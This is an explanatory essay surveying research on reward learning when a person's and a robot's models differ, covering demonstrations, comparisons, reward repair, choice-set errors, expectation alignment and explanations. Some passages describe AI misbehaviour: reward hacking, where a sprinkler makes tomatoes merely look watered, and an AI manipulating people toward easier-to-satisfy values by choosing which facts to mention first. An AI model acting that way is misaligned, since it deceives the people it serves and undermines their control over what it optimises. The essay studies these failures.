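The gain was small and depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that people had attended to it and treated their new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. When the robot weighted all demonstrations equally, the ones that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. When it used the weighting focused on the named feature in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit of naming a feature may therefore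 come from the robot knowing what the person is trying to show.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. A robot that starts from careless demonstrations may be fairly sure that the distance to a person doesn't matter, and it then uses its first few questions to correct that mistake. The new method adjusts the robot's starting beliefs before the robot asks anything. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features, treats the weights of unsettled ones as completely unknown, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The robot then asks the question it expects to be most informative, which will usually be about an unsettled feature.

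In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop, this approach beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one of the stove tasks. If the robot wrongly lists a well-covered feature as unsettled, it discards what it had learned about that feature and has to ask again.

The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they answer. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward after 10 questions (p < 0.001 for both), and using both worked better than using either alone. People also found the questions easier to answer with explanations (p = 0.002). But someone who thinks only about the laptop reveals nothing about how to balance the laptop against everything else. In the simulations with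 one unsettled feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse as these narrow questions continued.

Both user studies made the diagnosis easy, because Merker and colleagues gave the robot the true unsettled feature and told participants to care about every relevant feature. No participant was indifferent to the laptop, so the studies can't show whether the questions would separate indifference from inattention in practice. The robot also chooses its questions from a list of features it already has, so it will never ask about nests if they aren't on the list.

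### Repairing a reward written by hand

A reward function that omits the nests may still be right about nearly everything else, and so may one whose designer misjudged what the robot can do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes keeping the written reward and learning a correction g from comparisons:

new reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the robot trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. A person says which behaviour they prefer in each pair, and the robot refits g to all the answers so far.

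Suppose the person prefers the inland trip to the edge trip, but the written reward scores the inland trip at −8 and the edge trip at −4. The robot could raise the inland trip's score or lower the edge trip's, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. The training procedure favours lowering the score of the rejected trip, on the assumption that harmful mistakes in written rewards are usually scores that are too high. With nests along the edge, that is the right change. The procedure also discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with the person.

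The researchers tested the repair method on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In the tomato task, the written reward also increased when the robot visited a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered when they weren't. A computer used the true reward to answer between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round. In every task except traffic, the repair method did significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. Once the comparisons had begun, no alternative did significantly better than the repair method. But when the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato task, the method never got close to the best performance, so the written reward has to contain some useful information.

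Repair can also stop too early. Once the robot behaves better than the reference policy, the person's answers may agree with the reward, and the robot then has no reason to look for even better behaviour.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the person is right. The correction can be any function of a single transition, so it can fit almost any complaint about the edge path. If someone marks down a safe edge trip because they wrongly think it was reckless, the robot will lower the path's score just as it would for nests.

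### Which errors about people are harmless?

Even with the right features, the robot has to assume something about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in that assumption still leave the robot with a usable reward. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the robot's theory predicts for a person with reward R, and h(R) the behaviour such a person really shows. With unlimited data, the robot learns a reward that satisfies

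f(learned reward) = h(true reward)

One of their standards for a usable reward is that it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two rewards do this exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and the second is potential-based shaping. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. If the robot's theory would lead to a usable reward when it was correct, an error in it is harmless exactly when

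h(R) = f(t(R))

for every R, where t makes only changes of these kinds. In other words, the person must behave just as the theory predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

This test can't detect a wrong β, because someone with β = 0.5 acts exactly like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are all half as large. If a walker with β = 0.5 loses 1 point per step and dislikes the edge by 16 points, a robot that assumes β = 1 will learn a penalty of 0.5 per step and a dislike of 8. It will still prefer the same route as the walker at every cliff.

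However, this works only if the robot can rescale everything. If the designer fixes the penalty at 1 point per step, the robot will attribute the walker's trips past the first cliff (99.75% inland) to a dislike of 10 points instead of 16. It will then take the edge at a cliff where the detour takes 12 extra steps, although the walker would rather go inland. The result also assumes unlimited data. If the robot has only a few trips to learn from, a β that is too high can still make it far too confident.

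A wrong discount factor fails the test. Suppose a person who acts as if γ = 0.5 can take 10 points now or 20 points three steps later. They value the later reward at only 2.5 points, so they nearly always take the 10. A robot that assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this only by concluding that the later reward is about 3.4 points, since 0.9³ × 3.4 is about 2.5. When the robot plans with γ = 0.9, it will take the 10 points, although the true reward makes waiting worth 14.6. The learned reward has reversed the order of the two options, which none of the three harmless changes can do. This counts as a mistake only if the robot is right to plan more patiently than the person acts. The matched-dynamics assumption fails in the same way when the person has false beliefs, as it did when the robot mistook a fear of slipping for a dislike of edges.

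*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the robot's theory of human behavior can cause very large errors in the learned reward. The cliff example suggests why. A walker who goes inland on 99.75% of trips seems to dislike the edge by 10 points, while one who goes inland on 99.99% seems to dislike it by 13.2. If a small quirk that the theory leaves out causes this change of about a quarter of a percentage point, the robot's estimate moves by 3.2 points, which is enough to change its route wherever the detour takes 12 extra steps.

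### Options the person never saw

The formula for noisy choice also requires a list of the options a person chose from, and the robot may have the wrong list. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

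An invented example shows how quickly a robot can become confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. Thrifty shoppers value the cheap packet 2 points more than the flashy one, and the others value the flashy packet 2 points more. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both packets, then with β = 1 it expects a thrifty shopper to buy the flashy packet 11.9% of the time and the other kind to buy it 88.1% of the time. After one flashy purchase, the robot is 88% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging, and after three it is 99.75% sure. If it knew that the shopper had seen only the flashy packet, it would stay at 50%, because both kinds of shopper would have bought it.

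The same thing could happen at the cliff if the walker has never noticed the edge path. The walker will go inland every time, and the robot will infer that the walker strongly dislikes edges. In this case, the walker really is missing a fact, so the right response is to point out the path.

To find out which mistakes do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grids that contained lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list of the person's options instead of the right one. When the best route was on both lists, the average loss was close to zero. When the robot's list only had extra routes, the average loss was slightly negative, so the mistake helped. The robot assumed the person had rejected more alternatives than they really had, and because the person had chosen the best route anyway, this made the robot more confident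 in the right answer.

The average loss was highest, at 2.059, when the best route was only on the robot's list and the person had considered routes that the robot didn't know about. It was 0.228 when the best route was missing from the person's list but the robot's list included every route the person had considered. In one example, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and picked the slightly better one. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, which was the opposite of what the person wanted.

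Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options rather than a short one. If the list includes everything the person considered, the robot can at least see that they avoided something worse. The person may also choose something that isn't on the robot's list. Unlike the shopper's purchase, this choice shows the robot for certain that its list is wrong, so it can fall back on a safe policy.

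### Reading a lesson into an ordinary walk

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose actions that teach it, and a robot that assumes they are doing this can learn more from each action. But the person may not be teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found that a robot that assumed its human was teaching did worse than one that took the human's actions literally.

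For example, a robot in a village with two wells might want to know whether a walker likes only the first well or likes both equally. Someone who likes only the first will always go there, and someone who likes both will go there half the time. If the robot sees one visit to the first well and takes it literally, its confidence that the walker likes only that well rises from 50% to 67%. A teacher who liked both would make a point of visiting both, and might visit just the first well 5% of the time. A robot that expects teaching will therefore be 95% sure, after the same visit, that the walker likes only the first well. If the walker likes both wells and was just fetching water, both robots favor the wrong answer, but the one that expects teaching is much more confident in it.

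Taking actions literally is also less risky if the person does teach, as long as they adapt their lessons to a robot that does this. The robot will miss some hints, but it won't infer hints the person never gave.

### How a flexible model hides the fault

All these faults can make the robot's predictions worse, so poor predictions are a useful warning, but they don't identify the fault. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, because both lower β.

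Making the robot's model more flexible can also prevent the warning, because the more rewards the robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit the person's input by accident. This happened when a reward based on the laptop fit the input of people who were protecting their clothes from coffee. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a rich set of possible rewards would need a lot of varied input to rule out every wrong explanation.

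Even varied input may not help if the robot can also adjust the beliefs it attributes to the person. Suppose a walker passes several cliffs equally often. The ground is stable at all of them and the detour is always four extra steps, but birds nest at only half. The walker knows this and doesn't mind edges, but counts each disturbance of the birds as a loss of 10 points. The table compares the walker's habits with the best fit that each of three robots can achieve without knowing about the nests.

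| | Inland trips at cliffs with nests | Inland trips at cliffs without nests |
|---|---|---|
| What the walker does | 99.75% | 1.8% |
| Robot that can adjust only β | 50% | 50% |
| Robot that can add one dislike of all edges | 51% | 51% |
| Robot that can adjust the walker's fear of falling at each cliff | 99.75% | 1.8% |

The first two robots' models fit the data so badly that the robots have good reason to suspect their own assumptions. The third robot's model fits perfectly by inferring that the walker expects a 10% chance of falling wherever there are nests and none elsewhere. That robot has no reason to report a problem, so it will tell the walker that the ground is stable and keep walking past the nests.

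## Is there one correct reward when the two world models differ?

The methods so far look for a reward that is right for the person and that the robot can maximise in the real world. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that such a reward may not exist. In their account, people start with expectations about what should happen and write a reward that would make it happen in the world as they picture it. If that picture is wrong, the reward can produce something else.

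### Two switches

In this framework, an expectation specifies how often the robot should visit some set of states, with later visits counting for less. It consists of the states, a number k between 0 and 1, and a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than". A person at the well might expect the robot to reach the water (visits > 0) and never to land at the foot of the cliff (visits = 0). A person's expectations together form their expectation set. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that such sets can represent what people want, not that people keep these lists in their heads.

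A reward is human-sufficient if, in the person's model of the world, every policy they think the robot might choose under it would meet all their expectations. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one of the best policies under it breaks an expectation. A reward can be misspecified in this sense even when the only error is in the person's beliefs.

Suppose a robot can press a left or a right switch, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person thinks the left switch is safe, but the right one is. The person can only reward actions, so they choose a score for each switch. If "left" scores higher, the person is satisfied but the robot ends up in the unsafe state. If "right" scores higher, the robot ends up safe, but the person believes the reward will lead to the unsafe state. If the scores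 are equal, the robot may press either. So any human-sufficient reward in this example is also misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that a single reward can't always satisfy a person's expectations in both models.

The example depends on attaching rewards to actions. If the safe state scores 1 and the unsafe state scores 0, the robot presses the correct switch and the person is satisfied. A score for pressing "left" reflects the person's false belief, as the −14 for the edge path did. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states.

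Rewards for states can also fail to make the robot do what the human wants. Suppose a tourist wants a robot guide to take them through the old square to the museum. The tourist thinks every route crosses the square, but the robot knows a direct route that avoids it. Each minute in the square or the museum earns that place's reward, and the robot can wait in either. Crossing the square delays the museum by a minute, so it is worthwhile only if the square earns more per minute than the museum. But then the robot does better by staying in the square forever. If the two rewards are equal, the direct route is just as good as the one through the square.

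A reward for reaching the museum *after* seeing the square would work in both models. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a shared reward if rewards can depend on enough detail about what happened. In practice, though, a tourist who thinks the square is unavoidable has no reason to mention it.

### Working backwards from a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot infer the expectations behind the reward and plan to meet them. Their algorithm handles only two kinds of expectation, states to visit and states to avoid. They assume that the robot knows the person's model of the world, and that the person correctly works out which policies are best in that model.

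The robot can then rule out some expectations. If a policy that is best in the person's model visits a state, the person can't want the robot to avoid that state, or they would have rejected the reward. If one of the best policies skips a state, the person can't require the robot to visit it. So the only states that may be forbidden are those that none of the best policies visit, and the only states that may be required are those that all of them visit.

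Next, the robot searches its own model for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. It gives each listed state a variable d, which is positive if the policy violates that possible expectation, and minimises the sum of the d's. If the sum is zero, the robot acts without asking. Otherwise it asks about the states with a positive d ("Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?"), updates its lists and tries again.

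One of the printed constraints has no effect. It requires the visits to a possible goal plus that goal's d to be at least 0, which is always true because neither can be negative. A robot that followed it literally would have no reason to visit any goal. Requiring the sum to be at least a small positive number would fix this, and the working code may do that.

In the switches example, the robot lists the safe state as possibly required and the unsafe one as possibly forbidden, then presses the right-hand switch without asking a question. The results are less satisfying at the cliff. A walker who expects a 10% chance of falling considers the inland route best, so the robot puts the inland squares on its "required" list and the edge squares on its "forbidden" list. It can satisfy both lists by going inland, so it does that without asking. This is the right choice if the walker also hates the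 drop. If the walker only fears falling, the robot wastes four steps on every trip and never discovers the mistake.

Asking the person wouldn't necessarily help. If a fallen tree blocked the inland route, the robot would ask whether it needs to avoid the edge, and a walker who thinks the edge is slippery would say yes. A person's expectations carry over to the robot's model when they concern results the person wants, but may not when they concern means the person wrongly thinks are necessary.

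Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, in which a simulated person had a slightly wrong model. A computer answered the algorithm's questions using the true lists. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind. The comparison method, a simplified version of inverse reward design, rewarded every state that might be required, penalised every state that might be forbidden, and asked no questions.

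| Domain | What the person has wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Unaware of a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | The obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrain is | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

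The algorithm asked about a small fraction of the grid squares and took less than four minutes on average, even on the largest grid. An existing method that also asks questions couldn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan also guarantee that their algorithm never violates an expectation, but the guarantee depends on having a correct model of what the person believes. Suppose the tourist doesn't know about the direct route, but the robot's model of the tourist's beliefs includes it. The best policy in that model skips the square, so the robot will conclude that the tourist doesn't mind missing it.

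### What people don't think to mention

*Goal Alignment*, an earlier paper by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), explains why the obvious alternative, asking people whether they have left anything out, tends to fail. In its example, a person asks a robot for tea and describes a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard, and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can make tea with the poor leaves at the bottom. If it asks "Is tea all you need?", the person may well say yes, because it hasn't occurred to them that the robot might use other leaves.

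The plan is more informative because the robot can simulate it in the person's model and list everything that would be true at the end. The tea would be made, the leaves would be good, and the ladder would have moved. The person's real goal must be in that list, so the robot can ask about the leaves and the ladder separately.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) do not use the plan in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*. They look for bottlenecks, states that every successful route to the goal must cross. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may want to see the river and the city centre on the way. If they think every route passes both, they won't mention wanting to see them, and the robot may take them by metro.

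To test whether a state is a bottleneck in the person's model, the robot gives that state a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If it can still get a positive total reward, some route avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The robot can do this without knowing exactly what the person believes, by repeating the test for a set of possible models and collecting the bottlenecks from all of them.

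If the robot can pass through every collected bottleneck on the way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it first asks about those it can't reach at all. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. The robot may not need to ask about reachable bottlenecks, but it can't tell whether a satisfactory plan exists until it knows whether the person wants the unreachable ones.

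In 8-by-8 mazes, a robot using the method asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room layout of the same size, both averaged 3.2 questions. The preparatory calculations took about five minutes for only 64 squares, so larger problems would need a faster method.

In an online study, Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single question about a bottleneck. Thirty-seven preferred the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer for a tour guide, where the thorough robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five. No robot in the study acted without asking, so the result shows that people dislike robots that ask many questions, but it doesn't show that they value the single question.

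The algorithm also assumes that people answer correctly, which may not be true. In the study, only 68.1% of participants' answers matched the best way of carrying out the task, and almost none did on a question about loading coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues attribute these mismatches to differences between people's models and the robot's. If so, some answers may reflect the beliefs the robot is trying to work around.

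### Caring about things that exist only in a model

So far, the person and the robot have disagreed about how the world works but agreed about what it contains, such as museums and cliffs. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what a robot should do when the person values something that has no counterpart in the robot's model.

People can't directly observe much of what they value. They infer that a friend is happy from a smile and a tone of voice, but they want the friend to be happy, not just to look happy. In statistical terms, happiness is a latent variable, which a model infers instead of observing. People even care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet and whom none of their choices affect, so a robot can't learn from their behaviour how much they care.

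Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A mass killing takes place in some of these worlds, but the pictures show it only if it made the news. The person gives a low rank to the worlds where they see a killing and doesn't notice the killings in the others. The AI may conclude that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news.

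The natural correction is for the robot to aim for what the person values, not their estimate of it. But happiness, for example, is a variable in the person's model, and a robot might predict faces, voices and hormone levels very well without having any single variable for it. The robot inherits the person's mistakes if it plans with their model, but if it plans with its own, the thing they value may not be defined. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because a concept such as "tree" feels like a pointer to something in the world, and the robot has to find out what it points to. Trees are probably easy, since any good model of the Earth would include the pattern they form, but the concept of a ghost probably points to nothing.

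More training can't fill the gap directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can't give direct feedback on an AI's answers about things that are hidden from them too. For example, someone who can't tell a sincere smile from a forced one can't correct a robot that confuses the two.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each has a hidden variable that fully explains why the two are related. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if she could work hers out from either observation alone. The condition is necessary because Bob's variable could be X₁ itself or X₂ itself. Temperature meets this condition almost perfectly. Alice can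 work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable part of it, and once she knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one part from another.

Happiness is a harder case, because a single smile doesn't show whether someone is happy. The theorem allows for small errors, but a large one weakens the guarantee. It also requires both parties to make the same predictions about the observations. The walker expects a 10% chance of a fall at the cliff and the robot expects none, so they predict different observations and the theorem doesn't apply there.

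In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski doubts that translation is the right aim. He gives the example of depression, which people speak of as one hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI might understand each problem in detail yet have no variable for depression. It shouldn't settle for convincing people that they are cured or fall back on their cruder model. Demski suggests that people could ask the AI to use whichever model *they* would trust to keep track of what they care about. A patient can similarly trust an excellent psychiatrist to recognise depression better than the patient can, even if the patient couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

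### Preferences with a limited range

Demski's patient knows what they want to be rid of, but Stuart Armstrong thinks people's preferences are often less complete than a reward function requires. His *Partial preferences and models* describes someone deciding whether to walk or run home. They think about a few foreground variables, such as how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. Everything else, such as Sweden's GDP or the position of the Voyager 2 space probe, stays in the background.

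Write y⁺ and y⁻ for two settings of the foreground, and Z for the range of backgrounds the person takes for granted. A partial preference for y⁺ then means that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z in Z

The preference implies nothing outside Z. For example, the person would reconsider whether to walk if Voyager 2 were about to land on their head. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a more general kind of ordering, but the preference's limited range is the important point for a robot. A walker who prefers the inland route assumes that nobody is calling for help from the edge path.

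A reward function has to score those unusual states too. In Armstrong's view, someone has to construct the complete reward, because the person doesn't already have one for the robot to discover. This means extending the person's partial preferences to new situations and deciding how much each should count when they conflict. Different methods can produce different rewards that all match the person's preferences in everyday life.

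How a robot should treat a direct answer depends on whether the answer expresses the person's whole reward or only a partial preference. Suppose someone tells a robot they want money, and repeats it when the robot asks if they are sure. In the game defined by *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human knows the parameters of the reward, so the robot could reasonably take the answer as final. But if the answer expresses only a partial preference, the robot should find out when that preference stops applying, for instance by asking about a life with plenty of money, nothing to buy and no friends.

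### Telling people the facts

For many tasks, a simple way to avoid these difficulties is to tell the person what the robot knows and ask again. Once the person learns which switch is which, their model matches the robot's. If they also work out the robot's best policies correctly, any reward they consider sufficient will be correctly specified, because the two definitions are now the same test. The tourist, once told about the metro, can say that they wanted to see the city centre. Telling the person and asking again is also how we separated a preference from a false belief in the cliff example.

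Philosophers have long used a similar standard to define what is good for someone. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. Richard Brandt's version keeps the desires that would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that the standard is unworkable, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends a version of it against several objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences.

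A robot only has to consider what the walker wants after hearing one sentence about the ground, not what they would want after learning everything. That standard is practical, and it can also expose a mistaken preference. In *Being wrong in ethics*, Armstrong (2019) admits that he longs for a world where people spontaneously help each other, and that he had mistakenly pictured it as no less efficient than one with markets. He writes that if he recognised the flaw and still wanted that world, the preference would no longer be wrong.

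New facts can change a person's choice without changing what they care about. A walker who takes the edge path may switch to the inland one after learning that birds nest along the edge. The walker already cared about birds but didn't know that any were involved. Telling them the facts works well here because their existing values determine how to respond.

### When the facts take away what someone cared about

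Demski describes a harder case. A person tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, as does nearly everyone they know. The ghosts are central to how they explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. Demski gives three ways they might react:

- They might drop the ghosts but keep the values, and go on believing that lying is wrong.
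- They might drop every value they had explained by the ghosts, and be left with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- They might keep some of those values and drop others, perhaps by asking what they would have cared about if they had never believed in ghosts.

Suppose this person has a robot that spends half an hour every evening carrying food to the family grave. After the first reaction, they might want it to continue out of respect. After the second, they would probably want it to stop. After the third, they might replace the daily meal with a monthly family visit. The person knows the same facts in all three cases, so "what they would want if they knew the facts" doesn't determine a single reward.

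Demski changes the example to address the objection that the robot only has to predict how a particular person would react. In the new version, the person expects to find *something* to believe after such a shock, but doesn't trust that their first reaction would be a good one. They would want time to think and perhaps some philosophical help. A robot that treated the first reaction as their true values would overrule a wish they already have.

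Armstrong's method of splitting a preference into parts helps somewhat. He applies it to a believer who longs to sing God's praises in heaven, and assumes for the sake of argument that God doesn't exist. The longing may combine humility, ecstatic feeling, a sense of holiness and gratitude. Humility and ecstasy don't depend on the false belief. Gratitude may disappear, or may turn out to be one instance of a general gratitude towards parents and teachers. For the person with the ghosts, the evening meal might similarly contain love for a grandmother and enjoyment of a ritual, both of which could survive the news.

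But Armstrong notes that an idea like holiness can have an appeal that its components lack. He would mostly base the reward on the components, though a believer might reasonably object that the appeal of the whole was what mattered. The facts don't settle which to use, so this is another decision about how to construct the reward.

The robot's incentives could make this problem worse. Demski warns that an AI told to satisfy human values, while still uncertain what they are, has a reason to push people towards values that are easier to satisfy. If the robot's score depends on what the person wants after hearing about the ghosts, the second reaction is the easiest to satisfy, because it saves half an hour every evening. The robot could encourage that reaction without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention first.

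The robot doesn't always have to know which reaction is right. However the person reacts, they will still want water from the well and want to hear that the ground by the cliff is stable. But which reaction is right matters when the robot has to decide whether to take food to the grave.

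## When should the robot explain, adapt or ask?

A robot usually has to act before it knows why a person's behaviour doesn't fit its reward function. It can explain, in case the person is mistaken, adapt, in case they have a different preference, or ask which is true. The best choice depends on how likely each cause is and on how much harm a wrong response would do.

### Putting numbers on the choice

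The costs in this example are invented. Suppose that coaching a person who has a real preference costs 2 points, because it wastes their time and annoys them. Adapting to a mistake costs 10, because the person keeps making a needless detour. The right response costs nothing. If q is the chance that the person is mistaken, the expected costs are

coaching: 2(1 − q)

adapting: 10q

Coaching has the lower expected loss once q is above one in six, so the robot should sometimes coach even when a preference is the much more likely explanation. Now suppose the robot can also ask a question, which adds a loss of 0.5 and always gets a reliable answer.

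| Chance of a mistake | Adapt | Coach | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Asking is best when the chance of a mistake is between 5% and 75%. When that chance is 30%, asking is still better than coaching as long as fewer than about one in five answers are wrong, assuming errors are equally common in both directions.

In practice, most errors probably come from mistaking a false belief for a preference. If the robot asks whether a walker wants to go inland, a walker who fears slipping and a walker who hates the drop will both say yes. If the robot believed them both, it would adapt every time, and the 0.5 for asking would bring its total to 3.5. It would do better to say that the ground is solid and then ask whether the walker still wants to go inland. Much of the penalty for coaching comes from persisting after someone has said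 no, and a robot that accepts the answer avoids that part.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the robot is wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person is mistaken, a 50% chance that they have a different preference, and a 20% chance that the robot's reward function is missing something, such as the nests. If talking a person out of a correct choice carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for coaching is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, the same as for adapting. The calculation also treats the causes as mutually exclusive, although a walker may both fear a fall and dislike the drop.

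It also covers only a single decision. A needless four-step detour loses 4 points on one trip and 80 over twenty, while the robot has to ask only once. The value of q depends on the robot's priors, because behaviour alone can't determine it.

### The smallest correction that makes sense of a plan

If the robot decides to explain, it has to choose what to say. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this choice as a search. When the robot's plan is best in its own model but looks poor in the person's, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan best there too. Every correction must be true in the robot's model.

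Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

That explanation can fail when the person learns something new. Suppose they find out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan now seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation as one that remains valid even if the person learns about the remaining differences between the models. Here, the monotonic explanation is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

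In tests on block-stacking problems where the models differed in ten ways, the smallest explanations contained two or three facts and the monotonic ones contained three to five. Finding even the smallest explanation can be slow. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

The method can correct goals and action costs in the person's model, as well as facts about the world. This makes sense if the model represents the *robot*, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes it. A robot walking to the well alone can truthfully explain that the drop doesn't bother it. But if the robot is planning a route for a walker who hates the drop, making the same correction would mean telling the walker that they don't mind it, and the algorithm would treat the two corrections alike.

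Chakraborti and colleagues say that the person may accept the explanation or negotiate, for instance by getting the robot to update its model, but their algorithm doesn't cover that conversation. Zhang notes in *EAGER* that earlier work on model reconciliation mostly concerned the dynamics and held the other parts of the model fixed.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the person question a plan by adding a constraint, such as "go inland", and the planner works out what would follow. If a walker sees that the constraint adds four steps and still keeps it, the robot has good evidence of a preference.

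### Explaining to a commander with an old map

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search and rescue mission in which rubble had changed the building, so the robot's map differed from its commander's.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained plans by marking up the commander's map. Most of those who could say as much as they wanted pointed out every difference. When the researchers asked people to give as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation, much as the algorithm does.

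In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether the robot's plan was the best available, and lost 20 for a wrong judgment and 5 for each explanation they requested. They were usually right after an explanation. When the plan was already the best on their own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, which suggests that they found the plans hard to check.

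The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the commander would expect. The table shows the average cost of doing so.

| Robot's plan | Facts to explain | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

If the penalty for explaining a fact is less than 2 units, the robot should follow its own best plan and explain it. Between 2 and 7.5 units it should choose the compromise, and above 7.5 it should do what the commander expects. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of problems. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much readier than the other to ask for explanations, so a single penalty per fact wouldn't suit everyone.

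The models differed only in their maps, and the researchers paid participants to judge plans correctly. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a good plan once they have the facts, but it can't show what happens when someone knows a plan is the shortest and still doesn't want it.

### Letting the person correct the robot

An explanation can also help the person find the robot's mistakes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) considers a task where only the human knows the true reward and the robot has to learn it. If people can see what the robot has misunderstood, they should be able to teach it more efficiently.

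Explanations of a reward function can be divided into two kinds. The first describes the features and their weights, by listing them all, picking out the most important, or combining them into broader concepts. The second describes the robot's behaviour. The robot can show its best and worst routes, show what it does in situations where a wrong action loses the most reward, or show how much each source of reward contributes to an action's value.

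They also propose four tests of whether a person has understood. People can describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the better of several routes, or demonstrate the best one. The score for a demonstration is

1 − [ R(best route) − R(person's route) ] / R(best route)

This score works only when rewards are positive. In the cliff example, the robot values the short route at −4 and the long one at −8. A person who demonstrates the long route therefore scores 2, higher than the 1 given to a perfect demonstration. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst routes' rewards would fix this.

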